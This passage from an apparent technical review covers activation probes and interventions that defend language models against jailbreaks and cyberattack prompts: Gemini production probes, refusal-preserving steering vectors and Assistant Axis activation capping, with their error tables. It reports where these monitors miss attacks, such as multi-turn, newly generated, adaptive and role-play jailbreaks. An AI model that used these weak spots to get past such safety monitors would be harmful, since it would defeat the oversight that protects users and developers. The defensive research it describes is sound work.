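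Google has also put probes into production against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates from test sets, not live traffic. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
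| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases to Flash, about 8 per cent of prompts, the combined system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The main weakness is the high miss rate for newly generated jailbreaks, and the team acknowledges that its methods do little against attackers who adapt.

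They also found that the way a probe combines scores across tokens can matter more than the direction it uses. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts, because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe, which uses the highest score in any window of ten tokens, missed 3 per cent.

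### Removing the part of a vector that weakens safety

Instead of blocking a request, a developer can change the activations and let the model answer. But steering can itself weaken refusal, as Li and colleagues found, and removing the refusal direction from the vector repairs little of the damage. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use training to find a better direction to remove. They replace the steering vector v with its projection

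v* = v − (r̂ · v) r̂

where r̂ is the direction they are looking for, with length 1. They adjust r̂ step by step so that steering lowers the probability of refusal words on harmful prompts as little as possible. Two constraints limit the search: v* must affect the intended trait almost as v does, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Each constraint has a weight that grows while v* violates it and shrinks while v* satisfies it.

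The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests over these traits and seven attack settings, three of which use attacks absent from training. The last row compares the new vector's effect on the intended trait with the original vector's effect.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
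|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Intended effect kept | 105% | 88% | 113% |

The false refusal rate hardly changed on ordinary instructions, and on XSTest's alarmingly worded safe prompts it stayed within 3.2 percentage points of the unsteered model's. In one test with Llama, leaving out both constraints raised the rate by 50 percentage points and largely eliminated the intended effect.

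Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that weakens safety is separable from the part that produces the intended effect. The method works well, but the geometry allows another interpretation, because subtracting a component along a freely chosen direction can also add something new. For example, if the original vector v is (1, 0), where the second coordinate represents refusal, and the chosen direction r̂ is (0.6, −0.8), then the new vector v* is (0.64, 0.48). The original vector didn't affect refusal, but the new one strengthens it. This could explain why, in both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often with the new vector than without steering. The results therefore show that another vector, at less than a right angle to the original, has a similar effect on the trait and fewer side effects, but not that the original consisted of two distinct parts.

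### Holding a model near its default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) counters role-play jailbreaks by limiting how far activations can move away from the model's default persona of a helpful assistant. This is close to keeping the model inside a basin of attraction.

They first prompted three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's responses. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average for the characters that the model fully adopted. If v is this axis with length 1, activation capping replaces h with

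h' = h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v

where τ is the lowest value that the team allows along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. An activation with a value of 3 along the axis gets a push of 2, and one with a value of 7 stays as it is. Ordinary steering would push both by the same amount.

The team set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, roughly where the average default response lies. They capped activations at every token, in eight of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

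Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, so a quarter to a third probably still succeed with capping. The team chose the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, which may make the result look somewhat better than it would be on new jailbreaks. They did not test frontier or reasoning models, and describe production use as an open problem.

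As with the feedback controllers, testing for a natural attractor requires runs without capping. Lu and colleagues report signs of an "Assistant attractor" in one uncapped conversation. When the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, its activations moved away from the default persona. The activations returned after several ordinary requests for explanations, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

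But in the team's simulated conversations, the user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next response's position on the axis. So the activations may have returned because requests for explanations normally lead to the default persona, rather than because something in the model pulled them back. Repeating the same requests after the activations have been displaced by different amounts would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

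Using a fixed τ also means assuming that ordinary activations lie in the same place for all users. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages, using Qwen 3 32B. In all 30 languages other than English, the average default activation lay below the English τ. The gap tended to be larger for languages with less text on the web. They didn't test capping, but capping with the English τ would alter ordinary conversations in all 30 languages.

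The axis's direction also varies by language, with cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. This variation had little effect on steering. Yoo and colleagues steered the model towards the default persona during a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, and the share of clearly harmful answers fell from 51 to 23 per cent at the strongest setting. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the only statistically significant difference was 1.8 percentage points. A defender could probably use the English direction in other languages, but would have to choose τ separately for each.
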